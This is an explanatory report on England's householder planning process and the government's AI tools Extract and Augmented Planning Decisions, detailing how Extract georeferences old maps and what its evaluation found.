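# The UK government's AI tools for England's planning system: Extract and Augmented Planning Decisions (PlanAssist)

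## How England decides planning applications, and where the time goes

On 17 June 2026 the UK government presented two AI tools for England's planning system, the process by which local councils decide what people may build and where. Extract, which every council in England can now use, turns scanned planning documents and maps into structured digital records for an officer to check. Augmented Planning Decisions (APD) is a prototype that assesses applications to alter or extend a single home and drafts part of the officer's report. The government aims to cut the usual wait for these decisions from eight weeks to four (*AI tool to slash planning decision times*, 2026).

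Most building work in England needs planning permission, which the local planning authority (LPA) grants or refuses. The LPA is usually the district council, unitary council or London borough, but in a national park it is the park authority. Each LPA employs planning officers, who assess applications and either recommend a decision or make it themselves. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) sets national planning policy and funds both AI tools.

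A householder application is a request to alter or extend one home. Many small extensions don't need an application because national legislation grants permission for them in advance, under permitted development rights. Owners apply when their plans go beyond those rights.

### From form to decision

Suppose the owner of a terraced house wants a rear extension that is too deep to count as permitted development. The owner, or an architect acting as agent, fills in a form online, pays a fee and attaches a location plan and drawings. Council staff then validate the application by checking that every required document is there and usable. The first delays happen at this stage. Applicants enter the same information in different formats and leave gaps, as MHCLG's digital planning team described in *Data-driven development management* (2026), and officers have to chase what is missing. The legal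 time limit starts only once the application is valid, so a fortnight of chasing delays the owner but does not affect the council's record for deciding on time.

The LPA then consults the public. It writes to the neighbours or puts up a notice at the site, and under the Development Management Procedure Order of 2015 it must give people at least 21 days to comment before it decides. It may also ask its own specialists, such as a tree or highways officer. Objections take time to read, and their number may be rising. Maltby and Leow (2026) wrote in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system* that people now use AI tools to generate complaints and that councils receive more complaints than ever, but they gave no count. Both work for Faculty, the AI company helping to build APD.

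Faster drafting cannot shorten the 21-day consultation period, so a decision in four weeks leaves only one week outside it. To meet that target, an officer would have to do most of the assessment while comments were still coming in.

The officer usually visits the site to see things that drawings show badly, such as how close the neighbour's kitchen window is, whether the ground slopes and what other owners in the row have already built. The officer then checks the application against policy. Under section 38(6) of the Planning and Compulsory Purchase Act 2004, the LPA must decide in accordance with the development plan unless material considerations indicate otherwise. The development plan is the set of adopted local policies in the council's local plan, any neighbourhood plan and, in London, the London Plan. Material considerations are any other matters that bear on the use of land, including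 national policy, loss of daylight next door, parking and earlier decisions on the same site, but not the effect on a neighbour's house price.

So the officer has to decide whether the extension complies with the plan read as a whole, and whether anything outside the plan matters enough to change the decision. Some policies can be checked mostly by measuring, such as a maximum depth in metres. Others require a design to respect the character of the street, and two competent officers can disagree about whether it does. An extension half a metre over the guideline may still get permission if the house next door has one just as deep.

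The officer then writes an officer report, which sets out the application, the policies that apply, the responses received and the reasons for the recommendation. The recommendation is to approve, approve with conditions (such as matching brickwork) or refuse. An owner whose application is refused can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. MHCLG's statistical release *Planning applications in England* (2026) shows that LPAs granted 90% of the householder applications they decided in the year to March 2026. Much of the work therefore goes into confirming and documenting that a scheme is acceptable.

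MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) lists hunting for information, paperwork and cross-referencing policies as the tasks that take up officers' time. According to the government's June announcement, manually checking old planning documents takes an estimated 250,000 hours a year. That averages about 47 minutes for each application LPAs received in the year to March 2026.

### The eight-week limit

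An LPA has eight weeks to decide a householder application. The national guidance *Determining a planning application* gives 13 weeks for major development and 16 where the project needs an environmental impact assessment. In every case, the LPA can take longer if the applicant agrees in writing.

Councils often extend the eight-week legal limit with the applicant's consent. MHCLG publishes timing figures for "other" developments, which include householder applications, changes of use, advertisements and some heritage consents. Between January and March 2026, LPAs decided 90% of these within eight weeks or the agreed time, but only 56% within eight weeks. Excluding outliers, the share decided within eight weeks ranged from 11% to 96% across councils. For householder applications alone, LPAs decided 93% within eight weeks or the agreed time over the year. The headline statistics do not give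 an average wait.

Councils have a reason to ask for more time, because a decision made within an agreed extension counts as on time. The Secretary of State can designate an LPA as underperforming if it decides fewer than 70% of its non-major applications on time. Designation would be little help to the owner of the terraced house. It lets some applicants apply to central government instead of the council, but *Determining a planning application* excludes householder applications from that route.

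### Who takes the decision

A planning committee of elected councillors can decide applications, or the council can delegate the decision to its officers. Officers made 65,900 of the 68,400 decisions (96%) in the first quarter of 2026. Their share was around 75% in 2000 and has barely changed since 2014.

Until this year, each LPA used a power in the Local Government Act 1972 to write its own rules on which applications went to committee, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Streamlining the planning system*. Many councils let a ward councillor call an application in, or sent it to committee automatically once objections passed a set number. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 replaced these local rules with a national scheme, and MHCLG published the statutory guidance, *Planning Committees and the National Scheme of Delegation of Planning Functions* (2026), on 1 June. The regulations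 take effect on 31 October 2026, according to *LPA functions* by the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

Planning officers must always decide householder applications, the kind that APD handles. Telford & Wrekin Council's *Scheme of delegation*, which applies the new regulations, lists them first among the types that nobody can refer to committee. A neighbour who dislikes a rear extension can still object, but can no longer persuade a councillor to have it debated in public, so the officer report now always leads to a decision inside the planning department.

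### Three records an officer must find

To do the policy work properly, the officer has to know which special controls cover the site. The three most relevant to this report are the ones Extract is meant to digitise.

A Conservation Area is an area of architectural or historic interest with extra planning controls. Permitted development rights are narrower there (for example, a two-storey rear extension always needs an application), and the LPA has a legal duty to pay special attention to preserving or enhancing the area's character or appearance. An officer who did not know the house was in one would apply the wrong test, and a court could quash the permission.

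An Article 4 Direction is an order that removes the right to do certain building work without applying for planning permission. A council might use one to stop owners replacing original windows along a terrace. If staff overlook the Direction, they may tell an owner that no application is needed, and the owner then does the work unlawfully.

A Tree Preservation Order (TPO) protects specified trees, groups of trees or woodland from being cut without consent. The protected tree may stand in a neighbouring garden, with roots under the planned foundations. Full planning permission can authorise work on a protected tree if the building cannot go ahead without that work, so an officer who misses the order may authorise the tree's loss without having considered it.

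In each case, the answer depends on whether a line or point on a map includes the site. Many of the maps are old. In the UK government's *Building better planning*, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government's applied AI team that built Extract, describes decades of planning information held in paper files, PDFs and microfiche. The government wants all three sets of records on the Planning Data Platform, MHCLG's national website for planning data in a standard format.

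### How many applications there are

Public sources give totals for planning applications that differ by more than half. The most reliable is from MHCLG, which reports that LPAs received 315,900 applications in the year to March 2026, 5% fewer than the year before. That count covers applications for full and outline permission, for approval of details reserved at the outline stage, and for changes to the conditions on an earlier permission. It includes the rear extension, which is an application for full permission.

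Maltby and Leow give a figure of 326,200 a year across 317 councils, but don't say what it includes. It is probably an earlier total from the same official series. The 5% fall implies a total of roughly 332,000 for the year to March 2025, and 326,200 lies between that and the latest figure.

The "around 350,000" in the government's June announcement appears to be an older figure from the same series, rounded up. The *Planning applications in England* release for April to June 2024 gives 342,600 for the year to June 2024, and the number has fallen since.

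The figure of more than 500,000, which MHCLG used without a definition in *Data-driven development management* in November 2026, must include more than the official count does. Data from Planning Portal, which runs the main online service for submitting applications, may help explain it. The Portal recorded 49,135 submissions in July 2026 (Planning Portal, 2026) and 42,773 in May (*May 2026 market insight report*, 2026). Twelve months at those rates would give between 513,000 and 590,000. The Portal also covers Wales and handles types outside the official count, such as prior approvals, where the council checks only a few specified matters before permitted development goes ahead. Prior approvals alone cannot explain the difference, since LPAs in England reported just 5,200 in the first quarter of 2026. The rest is probably routine follow-up and minor consents, such as signing off conditions,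 tree works and certificates that a building is lawful. The 315,900 figure is the better measure of the workload of deciding planning permission.

The claimed householder share needs more correction than the claimed totals. The June announcement says householder applications "account for nearly 70%" of the total, i.AI's page gives 69%, and Maltby and Leow give 70% for "small scale renovations". MHCLG's statistics show that 151,900 of the 298,100 decisions in the year to March 2026, or 51%, were on householder applications.

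The higher number seems to come from a misreading. In the government's contract notice to bidders on Find a Tender (2025), 69% is the share of the whole "other" category, which also includes changes of use, advertisements and listed building consents. By the time of the publicity, the figure was being applied to householder applications alone. The two percentages have slightly different bases, because MHCLG breaks down decisions by type but not applications received, but this is too small a difference to explain the gap. LPAs received 17,800 more applications than they decided that year, and even if all of those had been householder cases, the share would reach only 54%. A tool confined to householder applications would cover about half of planning decisions, some 54,000 a year fewer than a 69% share implies.

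### Who is there to do the work

Planning applications have fallen steeply since a peak in early 2021, and were 10% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Yet local planning authorities still had 114,600 undecided applications at the end of March, well over the number they decide in three months.

MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026*, published on 25 November, suggests that staffing has improved a little. In the foreword, Joanna Averley, the government's chief planner, reports that the average department has grown and that keeping staff has become somewhat easier. But recruitment problems remain widespread, skills gaps still affect the service, and the pressure is worst in specialist and senior posts. The year before, MHCLG's *Local Authority Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025* found that 79% of LPAs were struggling to recruit.

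Outside bodies report worse staff shortages, and each has an interest in doing so. The public-service union UNISON found that one in ten council planning posts in England was vacant, according to Eichler (2026) in *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union*. The Home Builders Federation, whose members need permission from these departments, surveyed councils in England and Wales during 2025/26 and found that the average council had fewer than 36 planning staff and needed around 44, according to Housing Today's *New NPPF puts already under-resourced planning teams under further stress*. That shortfall of nearly a fifth is about double UNISON's vacancy rate. The two figures are compatible because UNISON's covers only posts that councils have created and cannot fill, while the builders' also includes posts that councils say they need but may never have had the money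 to create.

Some of the shortage is in particular skills, so more staff would not close every gap. In the 2025 survey, 93% of LPAs reported skills gaps, and digital planning was among the most common.

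## 2024 to June 2025: the first experiments and how Extract reads an old map

MHCLG first explored AI for planning in 2024, in a six-week project with Faculty, the company now helping to build APD. The project covered local plans, the policy documents that set out how much an area will build and where. Finding one figure or policy in them by hand is slow. According to MHCLG's *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the planning process* (2024), the two teams built a chatbot that answered questions about the plans, and a common way of classifying their contents.

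The chatbot searched the plans and answered from what it found. It was right 76% of the time when asked how many homes a plan provided for over its whole life, normally 15 years, and 59% of the time when asked about a specific period. Plans often give a total, a yearly rate and separate figures for each phase, which may be why the narrower question was harder. The team also asked what the local council was doing about climate change, and counted 43% of the answers as correct. That question has no single right answer, and MHCLG did not explain how it marked the responses.

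A chatbot that gives the wrong housing figure two times in five saves little time, because officers still have to look up every figure. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a system built today would probably do far better.

For the classification, the team ran a language model over more than 120,000 pages from 100 local plans and produced a standard table of contents. Each council arranges its plan differently, so a standard structure would help software find a particular policy, such as the one on house extensions. MHCLG concluded that AI had promise but that the results depended on the quality of the input data. Extract, which began a few months later, was an attempt to improve that data.

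### Choosing a problem and setting a test

In November 2024 MHCLG's Planning Data team started talking to i.AI about where else AI might help. According to MHCLG's *Extract* (2025), i.AI came back with more than 20 ideas, and the two teams chose to work on converting old planning documents into data. A product strategist who worked on the Planning Data team gives a slightly different account in Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), in which MHCLG pitched the idea early on and i.AI then put it at the top of its own list.

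One attraction was that the manual work was easy to measure. In one exercise, the Planning Data team had found that drawing the boundary of a single Conservation Area by hand took one to two hours. The government later gave the same range in its announcements as the usual time for converting any kind of planning document.

The teams planned an eight-week experiment to find out whether the technology worked at all, before they involved any users. They agreed measurable targets in advance for the text, the dates, the shape of each boundary and its position on the map. They used openly licensed documents and built a test set that paired each old document with its modern digital record, so they could compare Extract's output with a version a person had made. In April 2025 the set consisted of Article 4 Directions that people had already converted by hand, as UKAuthority reported in *i.Ai and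 MHCLG develop AI tool for rapid processing of planning data* (2025).

Placing the maps was harder than extracting the text, so the teams extended the experiment by four weeks. When it ended, MHCLG reported that Extract had found every expected text field and got 94% of the dates right.

MHCLG compared shapes using intersection over union, the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical shapes score 1 and shapes that don't overlap score 0. MHCLG counted a score of at least 0.8 as a match, and 90% of the traced boundaries reached it. A boundary with that score can still be visibly wrong. For example, a traced square 100 metres wide scores 0.8 if it is 11 metres to one side of its true position.

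The teams first set the position target at a fixed distance of 15 metres, but decided during the experiment that this was a poor measure. They instead required the centre of the traced shape to be off by no more than 10% of the true shape's diameter. Extract met this target for 82% of boundaries. A relative measure makes sense because a 15-metre error is trivial for a Conservation Area covering a town centre but serious for a single house. However, the new rule is stricter than the old one only for shapes less than 150 metres across. For an area a kilometre wide, it allows the centre to be 100 metres out. MHCLG said the results exceeded its initial success criteria, but it did not publish the share of boundaries that fell within 15 metres, so nobody outside the project can check that claim for position.

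Another weakness is that the final scores come from the same test set the developers used to measure each change to the code. They kept this set small so that they could test changes quickly. A system tuned this way tends to do better on its test documents than on new ones, and Extract did score lower in i.AI's later and larger evaluation.

### From scanned words to data fields

A planning order is part text and part map, and Extract processes the two separately. It sends the text to a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of writing. i.AI chose Google's Gemini, which accepts images as well as text, so it can read scanned pages, including handwriting. Gemini picks out the addresses and dates in an Article 4 Direction, and the permitted development rights that the order removes.

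i.AI uses a technique called structured outputs to keep the language model's output in a fixed format. The developers supply a schema, which lists the named fields and the kind of value each may hold, and the model can produce only output that fits it. Without a schema, the model might write the same date in three different ways or add a sentence of explanation, and planning software would reject the result. The schemas are MHCLG's own standards for planning data, so every record has the same form, whichever council produced the original document.

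The schema controls only the format of the record, so a wrong date in the right format passes. That is why the experiment scored dates separately and why an officer still has to compare the record with the page.

### Placing an old map on a modern one

In early 2025, language models could describe a map but could not trace a precise boundary on it, so i.AI linked several tools in a chain, with Gemini directing some of them. The *Extract evaluation* describes the chain's four steps, which are the same ones a council's mapping specialist follows by hand: find the map in the document, geolocate it, trace the shapes, and convert them to coordinates.

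To find the map, Extract locates the right page and cuts the map out as an image. Neither i.AI nor Google has said which component does this, but it is probably Gemini, which already reads the whole document. This step almost always works if the file contains a map, though it can go wrong when the map spans several pages.

Extract geolocates an old map in two stages. Gemini first looks for addresses, road junctions and landmarks on the map, as Larter (2025) explained in *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*, published by Google. Extract uses these to produce a map of the same neighbourhood from Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency. This gives the old map's approximate location, but not its exact position, scale or angle.

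For the exact fit, Extract needs ground control points, which are features that appear on both maps, such as a road junction or the corner of a building. A person working by hand finds each pair by eye and clicks on both points. Extract instead uses feature-matching models such as LoFTR, which compares two images and returns pairs of points that seem to show the same thing. Boring Magic calls the automatic search for these points the team's biggest invention, and MHCLG knew of no earlier solution.

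Every point on the modern map already has an easting and a northing, the distances east and north that fix a place on the national grid. Each matched pair therefore links a pixel on the old scan, *x* across and *y* down, to a real position on the ground. Stretching, rotating and shifting the whole scan into place comes down to finding six numbers, *a* to *f*:

easting = *ax* + *by* + *c*

northing = *dx* + *ey* + *f*

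Each pair of points supplies two equations, so three pairs are enough to find the six numbers, provided the points don't lie in a straight line. More pairs are better, because some matches will be slightly wrong and software can look for the six numbers that best fit the whole set. Spreading the points out also helps, because when they are all in one corner of the map, a small error grows towards the opposite corner.

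The method works poorly when there is little to match. A rural map may show few landmarks, and a housing estate may since have replaced the fields and tracks on a map from the 1960s. In i.AI's user testing, Extract could not place a Tree Preservation Order map from Stoke because it had no road names, addresses or council name. The map did name a bowling club at the top, which somebody who worked in Stoke might have recognised.

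Tracing starts with Gemini, which uses the rest of the document to identify the marks that matter on the map. The document might refer to a red line around a row of terraced houses or black shading over a park. Two other tools then find the edges. OpenCV, a free image-processing library, can pick out all the pixels of one colour, for example. Meta's Segment Anything Model takes a hint about where to look and returns the outline of whatever is there. i.AI told a reader of MHCLG's blog that its hints were single points, groups of points and boxes. The result is a polygon, stored as a list of its corners' pixel positions.

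Some orders describe the area in words, such as the even-numbered houses from 32 to 66 in a street. Larter includes Ordnance Survey among the tools Extract can use for tracing, presumably because its data can supply the outline of each property. Extract has trouble with dotted lines, hatching and crowded maps. It failed to draw the boundary properly on a map of Regent's Canal in Camden, which shows two Conservation Areas as well as listed buildings and development sites in various colours.

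The last step involves no AI. Extract puts the *x* and *y* of each corner into the two equations to get that corner's position on the ground.

Geolocating and tracing work independently from the same cut-out image, so one can fail while the other succeeds. The boundary traced from an Article 4 Direction for Mains Farm in Upper Beeding, West Sussex, had the correct outline but was slightly squashed and slightly out of place. An officer can fix that by moving and stretching the shape, without redrawing it. If the tracing fails, the officer can draw a new boundary over the old map, which is already in position. i.AI built the review screens so that users check and correct the two results in turn.

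In the headline figures from the 2025 experiment, 90% of the boundaries had an acceptable shape and 82% had an acceptable position. A record needs no correction only if its boundary has both. MHCLG did not publish the combined figure, but it would be between 72% and 82%.

### A Tree Preservation Order from scan to record

One of i.AI's examples is a Tree Preservation Order from Worthing, Sussex, whose map marks the protected trees with green dots labelled T1 to T11. The version of Extract that the government launched in June 2025 could not have fully processed this order, because it handled only areas. *Weeknotes for Extract planning data*, the project's diary, reports that i.AI added support for individual trees in November 2025 (Messer, 2025).

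The officer begins with a scan or photograph, because Extract cannot read paper or microfiche directly. MHCLG acknowledged that turning these records into image files takes significant work. The officer then opens Extract in a web browser, chooses "Tree Preservation Order" as the document type and uploads the file.

Gemini reads the title of the order, the date the council made it and the date the council confirmed it. The order also lists what it protects, in entries such as "T1 – Sycamore", and Extract turns each entry into a record with a label and species. Typing these out by hand is slow, and some orders cover several hundred trees.

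Extract then cuts out the map and lays it over the modern one, using the street pattern and buildings for the final alignment. Gemini finds the 11 dots on the cut-out and reads the label beside each. Each tree is marked as a point, not an outline, so its position is a single pair of pixel numbers, which the equations convert into a place on the ground. Until December 2025, i.AI located the trees in several stages with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It then found that one request to the newer Gemini 3 Pro took about as long and was much more accurate.

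The labels matter as much as the dots because they connect the map to the list. If Extract swapped the labels T3 and T8, both trees would still appear in the right places on the map, but each might be given the other's species, and an officer looking only at the map would not notice.

Extract then takes the officer through each part of the draft record in turn, with the original document in a separate window. The officer can switch the modern map to a satellite view to see whether there is a tree under the dot, since an error of a few metres can put the tree in a neighbour's garden. After moving any misplaced dots and correcting the text, the officer marks the record as complete. Staff can also reject a draft altogether, according to *A note on the technology*, written for council IT teams.

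Officers can download the finished record in a standard mapping format that the council can import into its own systems. They can also download many records at once to publish on the Planning Data Platform.

### The launch at London Tech Week

The government was already publicising Extract in April 2025, while i.AI was still testing it. The government's press release *Experimental AI could help councils meet housing targets by digitising records* claimed that the tool could do in 40 seconds what typically took a planner one to two hours. The Independent reported that the think tank Reform welcomed Extract but warned that governments regularly pilot new tools and then fail to scale them up, and that the benefits come only if many councils use the software every day.

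Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched Extract at London Tech Week on 9 June. The government said in *PM unveils AI breakthrough to slash planning delays* (2025) that, in trials across Hillingdon, Nuneaton & Bedworth and Exeter councils, Extract had digitised planning records, including maps, in three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand. Google's announcement the same day added Westminster to the list of councils and still gave the earlier figure of 40 seconds. Boring Magic later gave "under fifteen minutes" for the same experiment, which may include time for a person to check the result.

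The launch claim compares three minutes of computer time with one to two hours of a person's time, but a council also has to count the time an officer spends checking and correcting the draft. The government also said that Extract could process around 100 records a day. One officer could not properly check that many in a seven-hour working day, which would allow about four minutes for each record. Officers in later tests needed between 5 and 20 minutes to review even a good draft.

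The estimate of one to two hours also looks high for a typical record. It matches what the Planning Data team had found for drawing a Conservation Area, which is often a large and intricate shape. i.AI later watched officers work on all three types of record, put the range at 15 minutes to two hours, and assumed that most records took about 40 minutes.

It is unclear how much testing the three councils had done. The government did not say how many documents the trials covered or who operated the tool. Tom Shardlow, chief executive of Nuneaton and Bedworth, said that his council had "seen the outputs" and how they could improve its service, but he did not say that his officers had used the tool. According to Boring Magic, the experiment finished before any users were involved, and Messer dates the first release to council users to November 2025, five months after the launch. i.AI most likely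 ran the councils' documents through Extract and showed them the results. That would be a fair test of processing speed, but it could not show how much time an officer would save.

MHCLG's claim that processing costs about 10p a document is easier to accept. i.AI estimates that England has between 190,000 and 240,000 documents of the three types, so processing them all would cost at most about £24,000. Nearly all the expense of digitising them is staff time for scanning and checking.

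The government promised to make Extract available to all councils by spring 2026. It also said it would expand the tool to handle every type of planning document, aiming to help councils digitise all of theirs by the end of 2026. It said it might also develop an app for scanning paper documents on the spot. Google was to help with hosting and engineering.

MHCLG was more guarded in the account it published three days later. Its team wrote that the research problems were solved but the hard engineering was still to come, and that people would still have plenty of work to do after the AI had finished. It planned trial releases during 2025 and the full service the following spring. When a reader asked to see the same case handled with and without Extract, the team said it would run detailed comparisons with working planners and publish the weaknesses as well as the benefits.

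## July 2025 to June 2026: testing Extract and what the evaluation found

In October 2025, four months after the launch, MHCLG and i.AI began a formal alpha phase that they planned to finish in eight weeks. In an alpha, a government team tests prototypes with users before building the real service. According to Messer, the team narrowed a list of 31 LPAs to 14, half urban and half rural, that had published little on the Planning Data Platform and still lacked some of the three record types. These councils had the most to gain from a tool like Extract.

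Five people from four councils tried the first prototype in November. They could upload a document, view the result, and approve or reject it, but they could not correct it. The team had left out editing tools to find out whether the drafts would be good enough without them, and they were not. Users finished in under 10 minutes, which Boring Magic lists among the early signs of Extract's impact. But because users could not make corrections, this figure measures only how long they took to judge a draft, and producing a usable record would have taken longer.

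The second prototype let users move, rotate and redraw shapes. Six people from five councils tested it in December, most of them GIS officers, the specialists who manage a council's digital maps. That brought the total to eight people from seven councils. MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reports that five councils tested Extract, a figure that probably covers only the second round.

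Users liked the automatic placing of old maps best, because placing them by hand is the slowest and hardest part of the job. Few found Extract's boundaries good enough to adopt, and many redrew them. Some suggested that GIS officers, who are in short supply, could pass digitising work to colleagues without mapping skills and then sign it off.

The team also learned that it had partly misjudged the problem. Some councils already had digital records, but these had gaps or were in the council's own format, which nobody had time to convert to the national standard. A tool that reads old documents does little for these councils. The team judged the evidence inconclusive and extended the alpha into January.

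Extract was still in alpha on 3 March 2026, when the Planning Data Platform's *Roadmap* (2026) set out a plan to invite 30 to 50 LPAs to a beta, the next stage of testing, before opening the tool to everyone. By mid-April, MHCLG was doing what it called final testing with a small number of councils. Its team had also been visiting councils. At Adur and Worthing, staff tried Extract on their own Tree Preservation Orders, and Simon Millier, the councils' head of technology and design, saw "real promise for substantial time-saving". Any beta must have been short, because every council had access by 17 June.

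Sources differ on how many councils had been involved by then. i.AI reports user research with over 30 LPAs across six months, and MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) gives 34 for research and testing together. The government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* refers to trials in 20. The larger figures probably include councils that only showed researchers how they currently digitise records.

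### How i.AI built the test

i.AI kept its promise to publish an evaluation. The *Extract evaluation* came out with the national launch, and most of what outsiders know about the tool's accuracy comes from it.

i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents for which councils already had a digital record, and compared each draft with the existing version. The set contained 211 documents for Conservation Areas, 80 for Article 4 Directions and 122 for Tree Preservation Orders. For each type, i.AI picked 10 councils that reflected England's regions and its mix of town and country.

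For Conservation Areas and Article 4 Directions, i.AI drew the 10 councils from all of England and gathered every document it could find in their open data. Councils that published nothing online and didn't answer a request are therefore under-represented. Digital records of Tree Preservation Orders are scarcer, so i.AI chose among councils that had already published theirs on the Planning Data Platform. It took 3–4% of each council's orders, with a range of start dates. The set included documents from national park authorities only if a council had also posted them.

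This is a much better test than the small set the developers used in 2025, but every document in it had already been digitised, and Extract is meant for records that haven't been. i.AI assumed that the two groups are alike. However, councils may well have digitised the easy records first and left the faded and complicated maps until last. If so, Extract will do worse on the backlog than it did in the test.

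The Conservation Area documents were also mostly recent. They were typically appraisals, which describe an area's character, rather than the papers from when the council first designated it. The maps in appraisals are easier to match to a modern map. For the other two document types, i.AI used scans of the original orders.

### What counted as a good draft

i.AI gave most weight to the maps, which are harder than text to produce and slower to correct. A Conservation Area or Article 4 boundary had to score at least 0.8 on intersection over union, the same mark as for shapes in the 2025 experiment.

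Suppose a Conservation Area covers 10 hectares, and Extract draws a shape of the same size that overlaps it by 9 hectares. Each has 1 hectare outside the other, so together they cover 11. The score is the shared area divided by the total, 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, which is a pass. If they share only 8 hectares, they cover 12 together, and the score drops to 0.67. A shape of the right size has to share about 89% of its area with the true one to reach the pass mark, which i.AI describes as an 80% overlap.

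The standard for Tree Preservation Orders was looser. At least 80% of the trees and zones (groups, areas and woodlands) had to be close to the right place, which i.AI defined as within 10 metres for a tree and a score of at least 0.3 for a zone. A shape of the right size can score 0.3 with less than half its area in the correct position. i.AI's reason is that zones are usually small and simple, so they are difficult to place exactly but quick for a user to move.

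| Record type | Documents tested | What a good draft needed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation Area | 211 | Boundary scores at least 0.8 | 81–89% |
| Article 4 Direction | 80 | Boundary scores at least 0.8 | 40–58% |
| Article 4 Direction | fewer than 80 | Removed rights at least 80% correct | 69–88% |
| Tree Preservation Order | 122 | At least 80% of trees and zones close to the right place | 58–72% |
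| Tree Preservation Order | 122 | Every tree and zone listed | 90–97% |

A good draft can still contain serious mistakes. Ten metres is wider than many gardens, so a tree order could pass with several trees on the wrong side of a fence. The test for Article 4 rights required at least 80% of the rights Extract selected to be in the council's record, and Extract to select at least 80% of the rights in that record. A draft could therefore pass with one in five of the removed rights missing. i.AI set these pass marks to identify drafts that need only minor edits, and it concluded that Extract is unsuitable for use without human review.

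i.AI expects about two-thirds of all drafts (59–72%) to be good. That figure sits close to the one for Tree Preservation Orders because they make up around nine in ten of the country's records. *Extract is here* reported it as a result, writing that in about two-thirds of cases "only minor edits were needed". But i.AI had calculated the rate by comparing drafts with existing records. Officers did not edit the 413 drafts, so nobody knows how many of those that passed would have been quick to finish.

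The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, which i.AI produced by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own results many times and measuring how much the success rate varied. They are probably too narrow, because their widths almost exactly match what a standard formula gives if every document is independent. The documents of each type came from only 10 councils, and maps from one council tend to share a style, so the 122 tree orders contain less information than the same number from 122 different councils would.

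In the 2025 experiment, 90% of Article 4 boundaries had an acceptable shape and 82% an acceptable position. Only about half passed the new test, even though it used better AI models. The new test is harder to pass because it counts slight errors in shape and position together. The developers had also tuned the earlier version on the data used to test it, which probably explains much of the rest of the drop.

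### Why drafts fail

Extract rarely fails to find the map in a file, but it has more trouble working out where the map belongs. As the Stoke order showed, it needs printed names to find the right neighbourhood, so it can fail on a faded or blurred map even if the names are there. The final alignment is harder when the land is rural, the streets have changed, or the map shows only a single property.

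This helps explain the gap between Conservation Areas and Article 4 Directions, which had the same pass mark. Article 4 documents are often older, and they can cover open land, where a council might want to stop a field being split into plots. The slightly misplaced boundary for Mains Farm narrowly passed.

Tracing goes wrong when the drawing is crowded or hatched. The Regent's Canal map in Camden is typical of townscape appraisals, which colour every building by its contribution to the area and run the boundary through the middle. Drafts that pass can also contain tracing errors. In a 2006 order from Taverham, Norfolk, Extract merged two groups of trees into one, and the draft still scored as good.

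Some apparent errors came from out-of-date documents. In a few cases Extract listed trees that were missing from the council's record, and i.AI found that the tree had since been felled or part of the order removed. Extract had read these documents correctly, but an officer couldn't tell from the documents alone that they were out of date.

The comparison also assumes the council's version is correct. i.AI describes manual digitising as prone to error, so a few of Extract's apparent failures may be mistakes in the council's version.

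### Dates and names

Extract recorded dates more accurately than people did. i.AI checked the dates on which the council made and confirmed each Tree Preservation Order. Extract got the first date right in 93% of orders, compared with 66% for the councils' own records. For the confirmation date, the figures were 74% and 59%. Extract's 74% is close to the highest score possible, because about a quarter of the documents did not contain a confirmation date.

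Most of the councils' shortfall came from missing data. They had left the first date blank in 27% of records and entered it wrongly in 1%. For the confirmation date, 9% were blank and 7% wrong. The evaluation therefore compared Extract with what staff had entered, possibly years ago, and a careful person with the document open would presumably score much higher. Blank dates are still a problem for anyone using the data, and Extract fills most of them at almost no cost.

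Where a document had no date, Extract usually left the field empty. In 1–2% of orders it picked a different date from the same document. i.AI found no invented dates. i.AI could not score other text properly because too many of the councils' records were blank or inconsistent.

Extract copies the full title of the order, such as "Parish of Burrough Green in the County of Cambridgeshire" followed by a reference number and an address. Some officers complained about this because they wanted only the reference number. The full title is more faithful to the document, but staff who search by number may find it a nuisance.

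### The same document three times

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so i.AI ran the whole test set through Extract three times. In 64% of cases all three drafts were good, and in 22% all three were poor.

i.AI gives two figures for the documents in between. Its text says that "around one in five" got a good draft on some runs and a poor one on others, while its table gives 14%. The table agrees with i.AI's other numbers, since 78% of documents had at least one good draft and 64% had three, a difference of 14 points.

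The higher figure may apply to England as a whole rather than to the test set. Conservation Areas made up half the test but only about one in 18 of England's records. They gave mixed results only 10% of the time, compared with 19% for Article 4 Directions and 18% for Tree Preservation Orders. Weighting all three rates by i.AI's national estimates gives about 18%, close to one in five. i.AI doesn't explain the difference, but 18% is the better guide to what a typical council will see.

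An officer who gets a poor draft can upload the document again, and another attempt takes only a couple of minutes. About two in five of the documents that had at least one poor draft also had a good one. Trying again is less likely to help with Article 4 Directions, 42% of which failed every time, and it does not make a field with no landmarks any easier to place.

### How many records there are to digitise

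i.AI based its estimate of 190,000 to 240,000 records on the councils that had already published theirs, which average 560 to 680 records each, and scaled up to the 348 authorities it expects to publish. The estimate assumes that the published sets are complete and that the other councils hold similar numbers.

Only 20–25% of the records are on the Planning Data Platform, but the share varies a great deal by type:

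| Record type | Estimated number in England | Already on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation Area | 12,000–12,400 | 86–88% |
| Article 4 Direction | 9,000–16,000 | 18–30% |
| Tree Preservation Order | 175,000–215,000 | 16–20% |

Extract therefore performs best where the least work remains. At the midpoints of these ranges, fewer than 2,000 Conservation Areas remain, compared with about 160,000 tree orders, so Extract's value to councils depends almost entirely on how well it handles tree orders.

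The backlog of documents to read is probably smaller than those figures suggest. From a small sample, i.AI estimated that 40–75% of councils already have digital tree records available as open data, and that 50–85% have Article 4 records available this way. Many of these records need converting to the national format, a problem councils described to the team in December.

### From good drafts to hours saved

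Extract takes two minutes on average to produce a draft. Most drafts take between one and three minutes, and a few take ten. The officer's time matters far more. i.AI assumed that a good draft most often cuts the work by 75%, after allowing for 5 to 20 minutes of checking, and that a poor draft brings no reduction. Two-thirds of drafts are good, so Extract should roughly halve the work overall (two-thirds of 75% is 50%).

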